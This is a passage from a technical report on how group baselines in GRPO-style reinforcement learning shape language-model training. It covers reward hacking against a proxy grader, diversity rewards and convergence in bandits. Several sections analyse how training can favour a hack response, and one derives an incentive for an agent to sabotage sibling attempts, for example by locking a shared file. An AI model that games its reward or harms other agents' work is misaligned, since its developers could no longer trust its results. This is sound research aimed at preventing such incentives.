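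The objection is stronger against the repair that Tian and colleagues criticize, which sets a hack's advantage to zero. This is equivalent to giving the hack a reward equal to the baseline, and the baseline can be high when the policy hacks often. For example, a toy policy might produce honest responses 30% of the time, poor ones 20% and hacks 50%, with an expected proxy reward of 0.72. Setting the hack's advantage to zero has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.72, which is more than the honest response's 0.6. With a learning rate of η, the expected update raises the hack's logit by 0.070η and the honest response's by only 0.006η.

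If the program also excludes the hack's reward from the baseline, the baseline in a large group drops to about 0.44, the average over the other two responses. The honest response's logit gains 0.048, the poor one's loses 0.048, and the hack's doesn't change. The baseline affects these updates because the program multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on the response. Rewards no longer enter the advantage with fixed weights, so the proof that the baseline cancels doesn't apply.

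*STAR-GRPO* makes both corrections. It lowers a response's reliability weight when its two scores differ by an unusual amount. It then uses the weights to estimate the group's center and to scale the advantages. In the eight-response example, giving the spurious response a weight of 0.01 limits its advantage to 0.01 and the magnitude of each other response's advantage to 0.01/7.

Tian and colleagues test the method in two settings. In the first, the reward model interprets the policy's token IDs using a different vocabulary, so it scores something other than the text a person would see. GRPO raised that score from −1.9 to 9.6, and its responses reached the length limit by step 235. The STAR-GRPO run optimized the score of the properly decoded text, which rose from 3.1 to 4.9. Because the two runs optimized different rewards, comparing them provides little evidence about baselines.

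The second setting is a better test, because both methods trained a model on medical questions with the same proxy, a language model that grades answers against a rubric. A judge not used in training gave *STAR-GRPO* 0.317 and GRPO 0.271, even though *STAR-GRPO* had the slightly lower proxy score (0.549 against 0.564). This is evidence that the whole method reduces hacking. It doesn't show how much the baseline contributed, because *STAR-GRPO* also uses a second grader, shrinks the advantages of suspicious responses and skips groups it rates as too unreliable.

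Part of the competition argument is correct, because a single update does depend on which sibling responses were sampled. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the effect for original GRPO when every response is either right or wrong. A correct response's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct responses in its group. In a group of eight, that is 2.65 if it is the only correct response and 0.38 if seven are correct, even if its text is identical in both groups. Centring alone has the same kind of effect, giving advantages of 7/8 and 1/8 in these two cases when rewards are 1 and 0.

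With centred-only advantages, this variation averages out over all possible groups, but a training run samples only some of them. The toy policy produces three honest responses and a hack in fewer than 1% of groups of four. When a run draws that group, the group-mean update raises the hack's logit by 0.075 times the learning rate, about 18 times the average, and lowers the honest response's logit by the same amount. How much this step matters depends on the noise in the rest of training.

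## When a response's reward depends on its group

The proof that a group baseline cancels assumed that the other responses' rewards stay fixed when the scored response varies. This assumption fails for some rewards, because changing one response changes the rewards of the others. Such rewards are common in work on diversity. Whether an answer is repetitive depends on what else the model writes, so the training program has to compare answers within a group.

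*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward in a method called GAPO. The model picks an item from a list, and a valid pick earns more if it is rare in its group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which uses a classifier to decide which responses mean the same thing. It then multiplies each response's quality score by a measure of how many other responses in the group differ from it. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) divides the credit for a correct diagnosis among the responses that give it. Under all three rewards, when a response repeats the answer of another in its group, it lowers both responses' rewards.

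### The weight on a response's effect on others

Gao and colleagues derived what a group baseline does to such rewards. The responses are still independent draws from the policy, and the reward treats all siblings alike. A natural target is the average reward of the whole group:

$$J_G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\Big].$$

For an ordinary reward this is the expected reward $J$. Now define two functions of a single response $y$. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ is the total reward its siblings can expect when they appear beside it:

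$$\text{own}(y) = \mathbb{E}[r_1 \mid y_1 = y], \qquad \text{ext}(y) = \sum_{j=2}^{K} \mathbb{E}[r_j \mid y_1 = y].$$

Differences in $\text{ext}$ between responses measure the externality, the effect of one response on the rewards of the others.

Take the true gradient first. A change in the policy changes all $K$ responses, and each of them can affect every reward in the group. Each response's score therefore has to be multiplied by the group's total reward, which contains its own reward and its siblings'. All $K$ responses contribute equally on average, so the gradient can be written with the first one alone:

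$$\nabla_\theta J_G = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_1 + \dots + r_K)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

RLOO multiplies the score by the response's own reward minus the siblings' mean. Averaging over the siblings while holding the response fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_k^{\text{RLOO}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\, \text{ext}(y)\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big].$$

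Both have the form $\mathbb{E}[(\text{own} + \alpha\, \text{ext})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, and only $\alpha$ differs.

| Update | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the group's average reward | $+1$ |
| REINFORCE with a baseline independent of the group | $0$ |
| RLOO and Dr. GRPO | $-1/(K-1)$ |

Dr. GRPO's update also includes the usual factor $(K-1)/K$. Gao and colleagues call this centred-only version GRPO, and this report does the same when describing their experiments.

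An ordinary checker grades each response separately, so the externality $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$. Because the average score is zero, this constant adds nothing to the average update, so all three updates agree and the earlier proof holds. When the reward depends on the group, the baseline reverses the sign of the externality, and training favors a response partly because it lowers the rewards of the other responses in its group.

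A designer might reject $J_G$ as the target and want to credit each response only for its own reward, treating its siblings as given, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. Gao and colleagues point out that RLOO and GRPO don't do this either, since their $\alpha$ is negative at every group size. It approaches zero as groups grow, so with very large groups the two methods behave like REINFORCE without a group baseline, and never like the gradient of $J_G$.

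On average, the update pushes each response toward a higher payoff in the zero-sum game described earlier, where the payoff is the response's reward minus the mean of its siblings' rewards. With ordinary rewards, a response could raise this payoff only by raising its own reward, but when rewards depend on the group, it can also do so by lowering its siblings' rewards. Biologists study the same payoff in small populations, where selection can favor spite, meaning behavior that harms both others and the individual doing it.

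### A diversity bonus in groups of two

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, and the policy gives A 90% of the time. Each response earns its quality $q$ plus a bonus $\lambda$ if its sibling gave the other answer. With $K = 2$ there are three kinds of group:

| Group | Probability | Rewards | Centred advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.81 | $q,\ q$ | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 0.18 | $q + \lambda,\ q + \lambda$ | 0, 0 |
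| B, B | 0.01 | $q,\ q$ | 0, 0 |

Both responses receive the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the mean removes it. The true gradient on A's logit is $-0.144\lambda$, which moves the policy toward an even split. REINFORCE without a group baseline gives half that, $-0.072\lambda$, because it includes the bonus each response receives but omits the equal bonus that response produces for the other. The centred update is exactly zero. If A were slightly better than B, training would move the policy toward always answering A, however large $\lambda$ was.

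In larger groups some of the bonus survives. Let each response's bonus be $\lambda$ times the share of siblings that differ from it, or any other average over pairs in which both members of a pair count equally. The siblings' expected total then varies with $y$ by exactly as much as the response's own bonus does, so the bonus enters the update with weight $1 + \alpha$. That weight is 2 in the true gradient and $(K-2)/(K-1)$ under a group baseline. The fraction retained is

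$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)},$$

which is 0 for two responses, 1/3 for four, 3/7 for eight, and below one half at any size.

When every response in a group receives the same reward, subtracting the group's mean makes every advantage zero, so the reward has no effect on the update. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) encountered this problem in *Sample What You Say* when training a model to sample from a stated distribution. The obvious reward compares the whole group's answers with the target distribution and gives every response the same resulting score.

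DARLING's reward multiplies quality by diversity instead of adding them. For two responses with qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at distance $d$, Gao and colleagues write a reward of this type as $q_k(1 + \lambda d)$, and the group-mean advantage of the first response is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d).$$

Two different good answers get an advantage of zero, just as two copies of one good answer do. When two answers differ in quality, a larger $\lambda$ strengthens the push toward the better one, most of all in the most diverse pairs.

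### Where training ends up

Gao and colleagues first tested the identity in a setting where they could read off a model's entire policy. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer four-option prompts with a single letter. Each response earned its option's quality (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus equal to $\lambda$ times the share of siblings that chose differently. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy that maximizes the group's average reward gives the four options probabilities of about 0.54, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.04, respectively.

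After 500 steps with groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, including with $\lambda = 5$. REINFORCE settled near probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 on the two best options, and GRPO with groups of four settled near 0.88 and 0.12. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the four trained probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total.

The next test used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model was asked to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, with the aim of matching that country's distribution of answers. Each response earned twice the country's share for its answer, minus the fraction of the other responses in its group that gave the same answer. In expectation, the group's average reward is then a constant minus the squared distance between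 the model's distribution and the country's.

Suppose 60% of a country's respondents answer yes. In a group of two, the penalty for repetition is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves only the difference in target shares. Yes therefore always scores higher than no, and GRPO is predicted to produce a model that answers yes 100% of the time. The predicted share of yes answers is 80% with groups of four and about 73% with groups of eight. REINFORCE leads to 70%, and only the true gradient leads to the target of 60%.

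Training ran for 200 steps, with 256 responses per step, on 32,372 question-and-country pairs. Gao and colleagues then measured the squared error on 510 questions the model had not seen. The error on these questions was 0.197 before training.

| Method | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0.131 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

Team-GRPO is their estimator with $\alpha = +1$. They ran REINFORCE only with groups of two because its expected update is the same at every group size. With groups of two, GRPO's answers to the same item barely varied. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples agreed. Larger groups stopped this collapse but left GRPO's error more than twice Team-GRPO's.

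On the test questions, GRPO with two samples lowered the group's average reward. That average is itself the quality measure, so this failure isn't reward hacking.

In the last experiment, the model wrote free text. The DARLING-style reward used quality scores from a reward model and distances between text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), with $\lambda = 2$. Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts from real users and evaluated on 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, which draws ten answers per prompt, counts the distinct ones, and computes a utility by adding up the quality of the new ones.

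| Model | Distinct answers | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, $K=2$ | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $K=2$ | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, $K=8$ | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $K=8$ | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

The GRPO model trained with groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples when asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowered GRPO's utility from 3.83 to 3.44, as the formula for pairs suggests. GRPO had also moved further from the original model, which alone could explain some loss of diversity. But when the two methods were compared at equal distance from the original model, Team-GRPO's utility was still 0.84 higher with groups of two. These figures are averages over three runs of one model. A different judge,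 a language model from another family, ranked the two methods the same way.

DARLING's results look better than this. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight responses per prompt and a centred-only advantage. Their model gave 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, against 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO with a quality reward alone. So a diversity reward can work well with a group baseline. This is consistent with the identity, under which a good part of the bonus remains at $K = 8$. DARLING also multiplies quality by diversity directly, so a response with no diversity can lose its whole reward, whereas under $q(1 + \lambda d)$ it keeps its quality score. The two papers also used different models and reward models. Li and colleagues' comparison shows that their reward beats a quality-only one, but it does not show how much more diversity an unbiased estimator would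 have produced.

### Restoring the sign, or just raising the bonus

Team-GRPO asks how much the group's total reward would change if one response were missing. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set of responses $S$, computed as if they were the whole group $G$. The advantage is

$$A_k^{\text{Team}} = R(G) - \frac{K}{K-1}\, R(G \setminus \{y_k\}).$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on $y_k$, so its product with the score averages to zero. This leaves the group's total reward times the score, as in the true gradient. With an ordinary reward, the formula reduces to RLOO's advantage.

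In a group with answers A, A, A and B, all of equal quality, each response earns a bonus equal to the share of its siblings that differ from it. Each A earns 1/3 and B earns 1, for a total of 2. Without B the total would be 0, so B's Team-GRPO advantage is 2. Without one of the As, the other two would earn 1/2 each and B would still earn 1. The total would still be 2, so each A's advantage is 2 − (4/3) × 2 = −2/3. RLOO gives B an advantage of 2/3 and each A −2/9. These are a third of the Team-GRPO values, the fraction RLOO retains at $K = 4$.

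So a simpler fix here is to keep RLOO or GRPO and multiply the bonus by three, or by 7/3 for groups of eight responses. In the four-option experiment, GRPO with $K = 4$ and $\lambda = 3$ reached the same policy as Team-GRPO with $\lambda = 1$. This fix doesn't work for groups of two, because the bonus cancels and no multiplier can restore it.

It also fails in general when diversity is multiplied by quality. A response's bonus then depends on its own quality, while the bonus it brings a sibling depends on the sibling's quality. The group baseline counts the second effect negatively, so it penalizes a response for differing from good siblings, and changing $\lambda$ rescales both effects together. Gao and colleagues computed that, for graded qualities and continuous distances, the best $\lambda$ recovers on average 11% of Team-GRPO's objective at $K = 2$, 89% at $K = 4$ and 96% at $K = 8$.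 Careful tuning may therefore be good enough with eight samples.

Team-GRPO needs no further model calls when the reward comes from pairwise distances, because the program can delete a response's row and column from the distance table it already has. A judge that scores the whole set would have to run $K$ more times. With two responses, removing one leaves a single answer whose diversity is undefined, so the method substitutes an estimate made from that answer and the rest of the batch. Its updates are also noisier than RLOO's. In one exact computation at matched scale, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times RLOO's for the tested group sizes of four or more. Using more prompts per step reduces that noise but not GRPO's bias.

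To get $\alpha = 0$, a designer can keep the response's own reward, recompute its siblings' rewards without it in the group, and subtract their mean as the baseline. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) does this for models that generate video. This baseline doesn't depend on the scored response, so the update excludes the externality.

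### The claim that GAPO's estimator is unbiased

Anschel and colleagues feed their rarity reward into the standard GRPO update and argue that this is sound. Their argument requires that the reward not contain the parameters $\theta$ explicitly, that it be finite, and that any randomness in it be independent of $\theta$. They write that the last condition "keeps the likelihood-ratio estimator unbiased"; this estimator multiplies rewards by scores.

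The first condition is necessary, but the siblings' rewards can still depend on the scored response. For example, a count of how often an answer appears in the group contains no $\theta$, yet one response can change it for all the others. Even without a baseline, multiplying each reward only by its own response's score gives $\alpha = 0$. Subtracting the group mean then makes $\alpha$ negative.

GAPO nevertheless makes models' answers more varied, as intended. On lists of eight items from categories not used in training, the trained models sampled much more uniformly than the untrained ones. When asked 500 times to name something in an open category, such as a city, the trained 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different items on average, up from 24 before training.

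GAPO's main experiment can't reveal the bias because its target is uniform. If all valid answers are equally good, a repetition penalty of any positive weight favors an even split. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the penalty keeps 15/31 of its weight in GAPO's groups of 32, so the optimum is still uniform. A target of 60% and 40% would reveal the bias. The same reasoning applies to one version of Diversity-GRPO, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose reward is one minus the answer's frequency in the group.

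Arabi and colleagues show that a suitable reward can make the bias small even for uneven targets. They reward a response with twice the difference between its answer's target probability and that answer's frequency among the siblings. The factor of two accounts for the response's effect on its siblings, so without centring the expected update is exactly the gradient that reduces the squared distance to the target. Subtracting the group mean adds a term of weight $1/K$ that concentrates the policy on fewer answers. If the model can represent any distribution over the answers, this term moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers) when $K = 64$. In Gao and colleagues' survey experiment, the centred version had an error of 0.096 at $K = 4$, compared with 0.074 for Team-GRPO. At $K = 8$ its error was 0.073, about equal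 to Team-GRPO's.

### Win rates as rewards

Responses compete most literally when the reward is a win rate. A judge compares the responses in a group, and each response's reward is the fraction of the others it beats, with ties counting as half a win. Every win is another response's loss, so the mean win rate in a group is always one half. Subtracting the group mean therefore subtracts a constant, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

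The update raises the chance that a response beats a fresh sample from the current policy. The group's average reward can't be the target because it is the same under every policy. Suppose a judge in the toy case always prefers the response with the higher proxy reward. The honest response's expected win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.69, the poor one's is 0.195 and the hack's is 0.995. The updates to their logits are +0.114, −0.119 and +0.005, close to the earlier values of +0.091, −0.097 and +0.006. Win rates don't reflect the size of the gap between two rewards, but if the judge ranks responses consistently, beating others in the group still means ranking higher.

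If the judge's preferences form a cycle, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there may be no best policy, and training can keep shifting toward whichever answer beats the current favorite. When the reward combines a win rate with an ordinary reward, subtracting the group mean also changes their balance. In groups of $K$ responses, it multiplies the ordinary part by $(K-1)/K$ and leaves the win rate part unchanged, which doubles the win rate's relative weight in groups of two and matters little in large groups.

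*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write long answers using rewards from tournaments within each group. According to the paper, the reward curve can't show whether training has converged, because the opponents change as the policy does, so it relies on outside benchmarks. After one pass through the training data, its best setting scored 52.28 overall, about six points above simple pairwise comparison. Such rewards can evidently improve a model even though a response can gain reward only at the expense of others in its group.

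### Attempts that share an environment

When language models act as agents, running commands or editing files over many steps, several attempts at a task may run at once. If the attempts share only randomness, such as the schedule of random events in *Luck Is Not Skill*, the leave-one-out baseline remains unbiased because no attempt can change another's events.

The situation changes if the attempts can affect one another, for instance by writing to the same files or using up the same server. Imagine that each of the $K$ copies has its own parameters $\theta_k$, all currently equal to $\theta$. The score of attempt $k$ then measures how reward changes with that copy's behavior alone, and the leave-one-out update for it averages

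$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_k}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \neq k} r_j \Big].$$

An action that lowers the siblings' rewards raises this quantity. Gao and colleagues tested only rewards computed from sets of finished responses, so the application to interacting agents is an inference from the algebra.

Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time, and an agent can lock a shared file. The lock cuts every sibling's chance of success to 10% and leaves the agent's own unchanged. Locking the file adds 0.4 to the agent's expected leave-one-out advantage, even though an ordinary checker grades each attempt only on whether it succeeded. Training would favor the lock even if it lowered the agent's own chance of success, as long as the drop was less than 40 percentage points. Larger groups don't weaken this incentive when the lock harms all siblings equally. If the lock harmed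 only one of seven siblings, the gain would be about 0.06.

The baseline would penalize help in the same way. If an agent repaired a shared tool and raised its own chance of success by 0.3 and each sibling's by 0.4, its expected advantage would fall by 0.1.

Giving each attempt its own copy of the environment removes the problem, because the attempts can no longer affect one another's results. When the task requires them to interact, the baseline can come from independent episodes instead, as in some multi-agent versions of GRPO that Gao and colleagues list as unaffected. With individual rewards, this removes the reward for harming another agent but gives no credit for helping one. Crediting help would require rewarding each agent for the group's total.

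## What a baseline does change: noise and the course of training

When each response's reward depends on that response alone, subtracting a group average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. Developers use baselines to reduce variance, but some baselines increase it, and two baselines with the same variance can produce different trained models.

### How noisy an update is

The variance of a gradient estimate is the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of the error.

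The earlier example has a prompt with one correct answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0). The policy gives the correct one 30% of the time, and the gradient is 0.21. Without a baseline, one sample gives an estimate of 0.7 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the estimate's standard deviation is 0.32.

If we add 10 to both rewards, a correct answer gives 11 × 0.7 = 7.7 and a wrong one gives 10 × (−0.3) = −3.0. The average is still 0.3 × 7.7 − 0.7 × 3.0 = 0.21, but the standard deviation is now 4.9, about 23 times the gradient. Averaging $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$, so it takes about 545 samples to make the typical error as small as the gradient, compared with three for the original rewards.

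Subtracting a baseline that includes the extra 10 removes the problem. For groups of eight responses, the standard deviation of the update is:

| Baseline | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 1.734 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Exact expected reward | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Variance-minimizing | 0 | 0 |

A baseline can also add noise. In groups of two with the original rewards, the standard deviation is 0.247 with the leave-one-out baseline and 0.227 without it, because the other sample's reward alone is a poor estimate of the expected reward.

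Noise in the gradient estimate limits the step size. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) starts from a standard bound on the progress of one gradient step. For small steps, the guaranteed gain grows in proportion to the step size, while the penalty for noise grows with the variance times the square of the step size. A noisier estimate therefore calls for more and smaller steps.

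### Which baseline is least noisy

The variance-minimizing baseline is a weighted average of rewards, in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its score:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\, \|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

In the example, the correct answer is rarer and has the longer score (0.7 against 0.3), so its reward gets more weight and $b^*$ is 0.7 instead of the mean reward, 0.3. The estimate is then (1 − 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.21 for a correct answer and (0 − 0.7) × (−0.3) = 0.21 for a wrong one, so the table shows no noise. With more than two answers, some noise generally remains.

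*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes the expected reward as the baseline that minimizes variance, which is true for the advantage but not always for the update, because the update multiplies the advantage by the score. The baseline that minimizes the update's variance, $b^*$, differs from the expected reward whenever reward is correlated with the squared length of the score. Few training runs could use $b^*$ in practice, because computing it requires the size of each response's gradient. The paper mentions an approximation called OPO, which weights rewards by response length instead.

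Most methods therefore try to estimate the expected reward. The leave-one-out mean estimates it from $K-1$ samples. For 0/1 rewards and a prompt that the model solves half the time, Venkatraman and colleagues calculate a typical error of 0.19 in the baseline with groups of eight and 0.13 with groups of 16. If the batch size is fixed, doubling the group size halves the number of different prompts in a batch. A critic can learn from many prompts at once, but a badly fitted critic may be noisier than the group mean.

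Xu and Ding's method, SPO, samples one response per prompt and keeps a running estimate $\hat v$ of the model's success rate on each prompt. After each reward it updates

$$\hat v \leftarrow \hat v + \eta\,(r - \hat v),$$

with a larger $\eta$ when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered that prompt. The program starts each estimate from eight responses and computes the advantage before updating $\hat v$, so the current response can't affect its own baseline. When Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, this baseline made the variance of the advantages nearly 50% lower than that of the raw rewards.

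On five mathematics competitions, SPO reached 63.8% accuracy with majority voting over 32 answers, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. SPO also differs from GRPO in how it normalizes advantages and chooses prompts, so the baseline may not be responsible for the gain. Xu and Ding isolated the baseline better in an ablation that removed $\hat v$ from the advantage but still centered and scaled advantages across the whole batch. Accuracy dropped sharply. The ablated run still subtracted an average over all prompts, but it no longer had a baseline that distinguished easy prompts from hard ones.

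### Equal expected steps, different runs

The expected update describes one step from one policy. The program then samples from a new policy, which depends on the noise in that step.

In the earlier example with 10 added to both rewards, the policy takes one step with a single sample and a learning rate of 1. Without a baseline, 30% of runs sample the correct answer, and the step raises its probability to 99.9%. The other 70% sample the wrong answer, and the step lowers the correct answer's probability to 2%. With the exact expected reward as the baseline, the same samples lead to probabilities of 41% and 32%. The logit changes by 0.21 on average with or without the baseline.

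The runs that fell to 2% have little chance of drawing the correct answer on the next step. If they draw the wrong one again, its high raw reward reinforces it further. On-policy training can amplify an unlucky draw because the draw changes the data the run collects next.

### Baselines that let a run settle on a poor answer

Chung and colleagues showed that this feedback can be permanent. They studied bandits, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of a few arms and receives a reward, much like a model with one prompt and a few possible responses. Their main results are for natural policy gradient. With one logit per arm, sampling arm $a$ changes that arm's logit by

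$$\eta\, \frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$$

and leaves the others alone. Under the ordinary gradient, the sampled arm's logit changes by $\eta\,(r(a) - b)(1 - \pi(a))$, which shrinks to nothing as the arm becomes certain. The natural gradient step doesn't shrink in this way unless $r(a) - b$ does.

In the simplest case, the good arm gives a reward of 1, the bad arm gives 0, the step size is constant, and the baseline is a fixed negative number. The bad arm's reward is above the baseline, so each draw of the bad arm reinforces it by at least a fixed amount. During a streak of bad draws, the good arm's probability falls exponentially, fast enough that the streak has a nonzero chance of lasting forever. When the baseline was −1, the share of runs that settled on the bad arm was 5%, 14% and 22% at three increasing step sizes. Any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 prevents runs from settling on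 the bad arm, because drawing either arm then raises the good arm's probability.

Variance could still explain that example, because the negative baseline also makes the gradient estimates noisy. Chung and colleagues therefore compared baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$, which give the same variance at any given policy. In the two-arm problem, a run with a baseline 1.5 below $b^*$ can get stuck on the bad arm forever. With a baseline 1.5 above $b^*$, the good arm's probability eventually gets arbitrarily close to one, although it isn't guaranteed to stay there.

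Their three-arm example is more surprising, because the variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ fails. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. If the policy starts uniform, $b^*$ is about 0.57, so drawing the second-best arm makes that arm more likely. As its probability grows, $b^*$ falls toward 0.5, and the run has a positive probability of never drawing the best arm again. A fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives higher variance, but the policy converges to the best arm with probability one, because only that arm's reward exceeds the baseline.

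This failure seems uncommon when training starts from a uniform policy, where the variance-minimizing baseline did very well in 40 simulated runs. It was clearer when the initial policy strongly favored the worse arms.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) analyzes natural policy gradient with one sample per step, using the baseline that most methods try to estimate, the policy's expected reward $J$. When all rewards are positive and the step size is constant, training without a baseline has a positive probability of converging to poor arms. With the exact $J$ as the baseline, training converges to the best arm with probability one, and the remaining gap in expected reward after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

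Mei and colleagues explain the difference by how fast repeated draws of one arm concentrate the policy on it. Without a baseline, $t$ draws in a row raise the arm's logit in proportion to $t$, so the probability of drawing any other arm falls exponentially. With the baseline, the arm's advantage $r(a) - J$ shrinks as the arm takes over, because $J$ approaches $r(a)$. The logit then grows only like $\log t$, and the probability of drawing another arm falls no faster than $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps is infinite, so the run eventually draws another arm. Variance can't explain the difference, because it grows without limit with or without the baseline as the policy concentrates on one arm. The natural gradient divides by each arm's probability, and the other arms' probabilities approach zero.

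These guarantees have demanding conditions. A constant step size suffices if the observed reward is the sampled arm's true mean reward. If rewards are noisy, the proof uses a step size that depends on that mean and on $J$, which would both be unavailable in real training. Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the baseline is only an estimate, as the leave-one-out mean is. Convergence can also be extremely slow. In one simulation with 20 arms, the policy started with 88% of its probability on an arm with a reward of 0.95 and took about eight million steps to move to the best arm, which had a reward of 0.97.

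For the ordinary policy gradient, however, Chung and colleagues prove that with two arms and any bounded baseline, the run converges to the better arm, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite). The baseline still affected what happened within a limited number of steps. In three-arm simulations with a constant step size, some runs with a low baseline failed to reach the best arm in that time. The pattern was weaker in a grid world that required many moves per episode. Whether the baseline was above or below $b^*$ made little difference there at first, and the higher baseline did worse when Chung and colleagues scaled the offsets to the size of the rewards at stake.

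### Evidence from language models

Venkatraman and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect in language models. They trained models with about four billion parameters, keeping the policy's training settings the same and changing only the baseline. The ranking of the methods depended on the task. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse on Sudoku.

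Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a mixture, called TETHER, that starts from the leave-one-out mean and gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. On Sudoku, the mixture recovered much of the performance lost by using the critic alone, and by the end it gave the critic more weight than on any other task. So the critic became useful, but a run that depended on it from the start never caught up. They suggest that the poorly fitted critic slowed early learning and that the effects compounded. This resembles the feedback in the bandit results, but with two or three runs per setting, the evidence is only suggestive.

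Their experiments, like Xu and Ding's, measure task performance over a limited run. They don't test whether a model can settle permanently on a poor answer or whether the baseline affects when the model learns a hack.

### What this means for hacking

The bandit theorems do apply to the toy policy with honest, poor and hacked responses, because its rewards of 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0 are fixed and positive. Under natural policy gradient with one sample per step, a constant step size and no baseline, some runs will drive the hack's probability to zero. Under the same conditions but with the exact expected reward as the baseline, runs converge with probability one to always hacking. Both methods have the same expected update at every policy and the same optimum. The baseline makes the optimizer better at finding the response with the highest proxy reward, which here is the hack.

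A baseline that makes the model commit more slowly to one response can also reduce hacking. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct program, 0.7 to a hack that passes most of the tests, and 0 to everything else, the same rewards as in Chung and colleagues' three-arm example. The objective now favors the correct program, but a run with the variance-minimizing baseline can get stuck on the hack, while a baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the correct program. Slower commitment can therefore increase hacking when the hack is the best-rewarded response, and reduce it when the hack is only a well-rewarded response that the model finds early.

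Language models share parameters across responses and usually train with ordinary gradients, so these examples don't predict how often a real run will hack. They do show that a baseline can change which runs learn a hack, and how soon, while the objective stays the same. Chance also affects whether any one run learns a hack, so a useful comparison needs many runs with a group baseline and many without. Even then, a difference in how often runs hack could come from noise or from a different expected update.

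Varying the learning rate is one way to separate the two explanations. Chung and colleagues found that baselines have weaker effects at small learning rates, where the noise in individual updates has more chance to average out. If two methods have the same expected update, their runs should become more alike as the learning rate falls and the number of steps rises to compensate. A difference in hacking that persists would be evidence that the expected updates differ.

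## Dividing by the group's standard deviation or by response length

Unlike Dr. GRPO, the original GRPO divides each centred advantage by the group's standard deviation and each response's weight by its length. Either division makes the weights on rewards in the update vary, so it can change the expected update.

The standard deviation mostly affects how much each prompt counts. Length affects which responses training favors on a single prompt.

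### From a weighting to an objective

Suppose the checker gives a reward of 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the probability that it accepts the model's response to a given prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that for a large family of advantages, training performs gradient ascent on some function $h(p)$, and they explained how to find $h$.

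Take one response and let $s$ be the number of its $K-1$ siblings that the checker accepts. For a given $s$, the response's advantage can take only two values. Write $b_s$ for the value if the checker accepts the response and $a_s$ for the value if it doesn't. Now hold $s$ fixed and average over the response. The accepted responses have total probability $p$ and the rejected ones $1-p$, so

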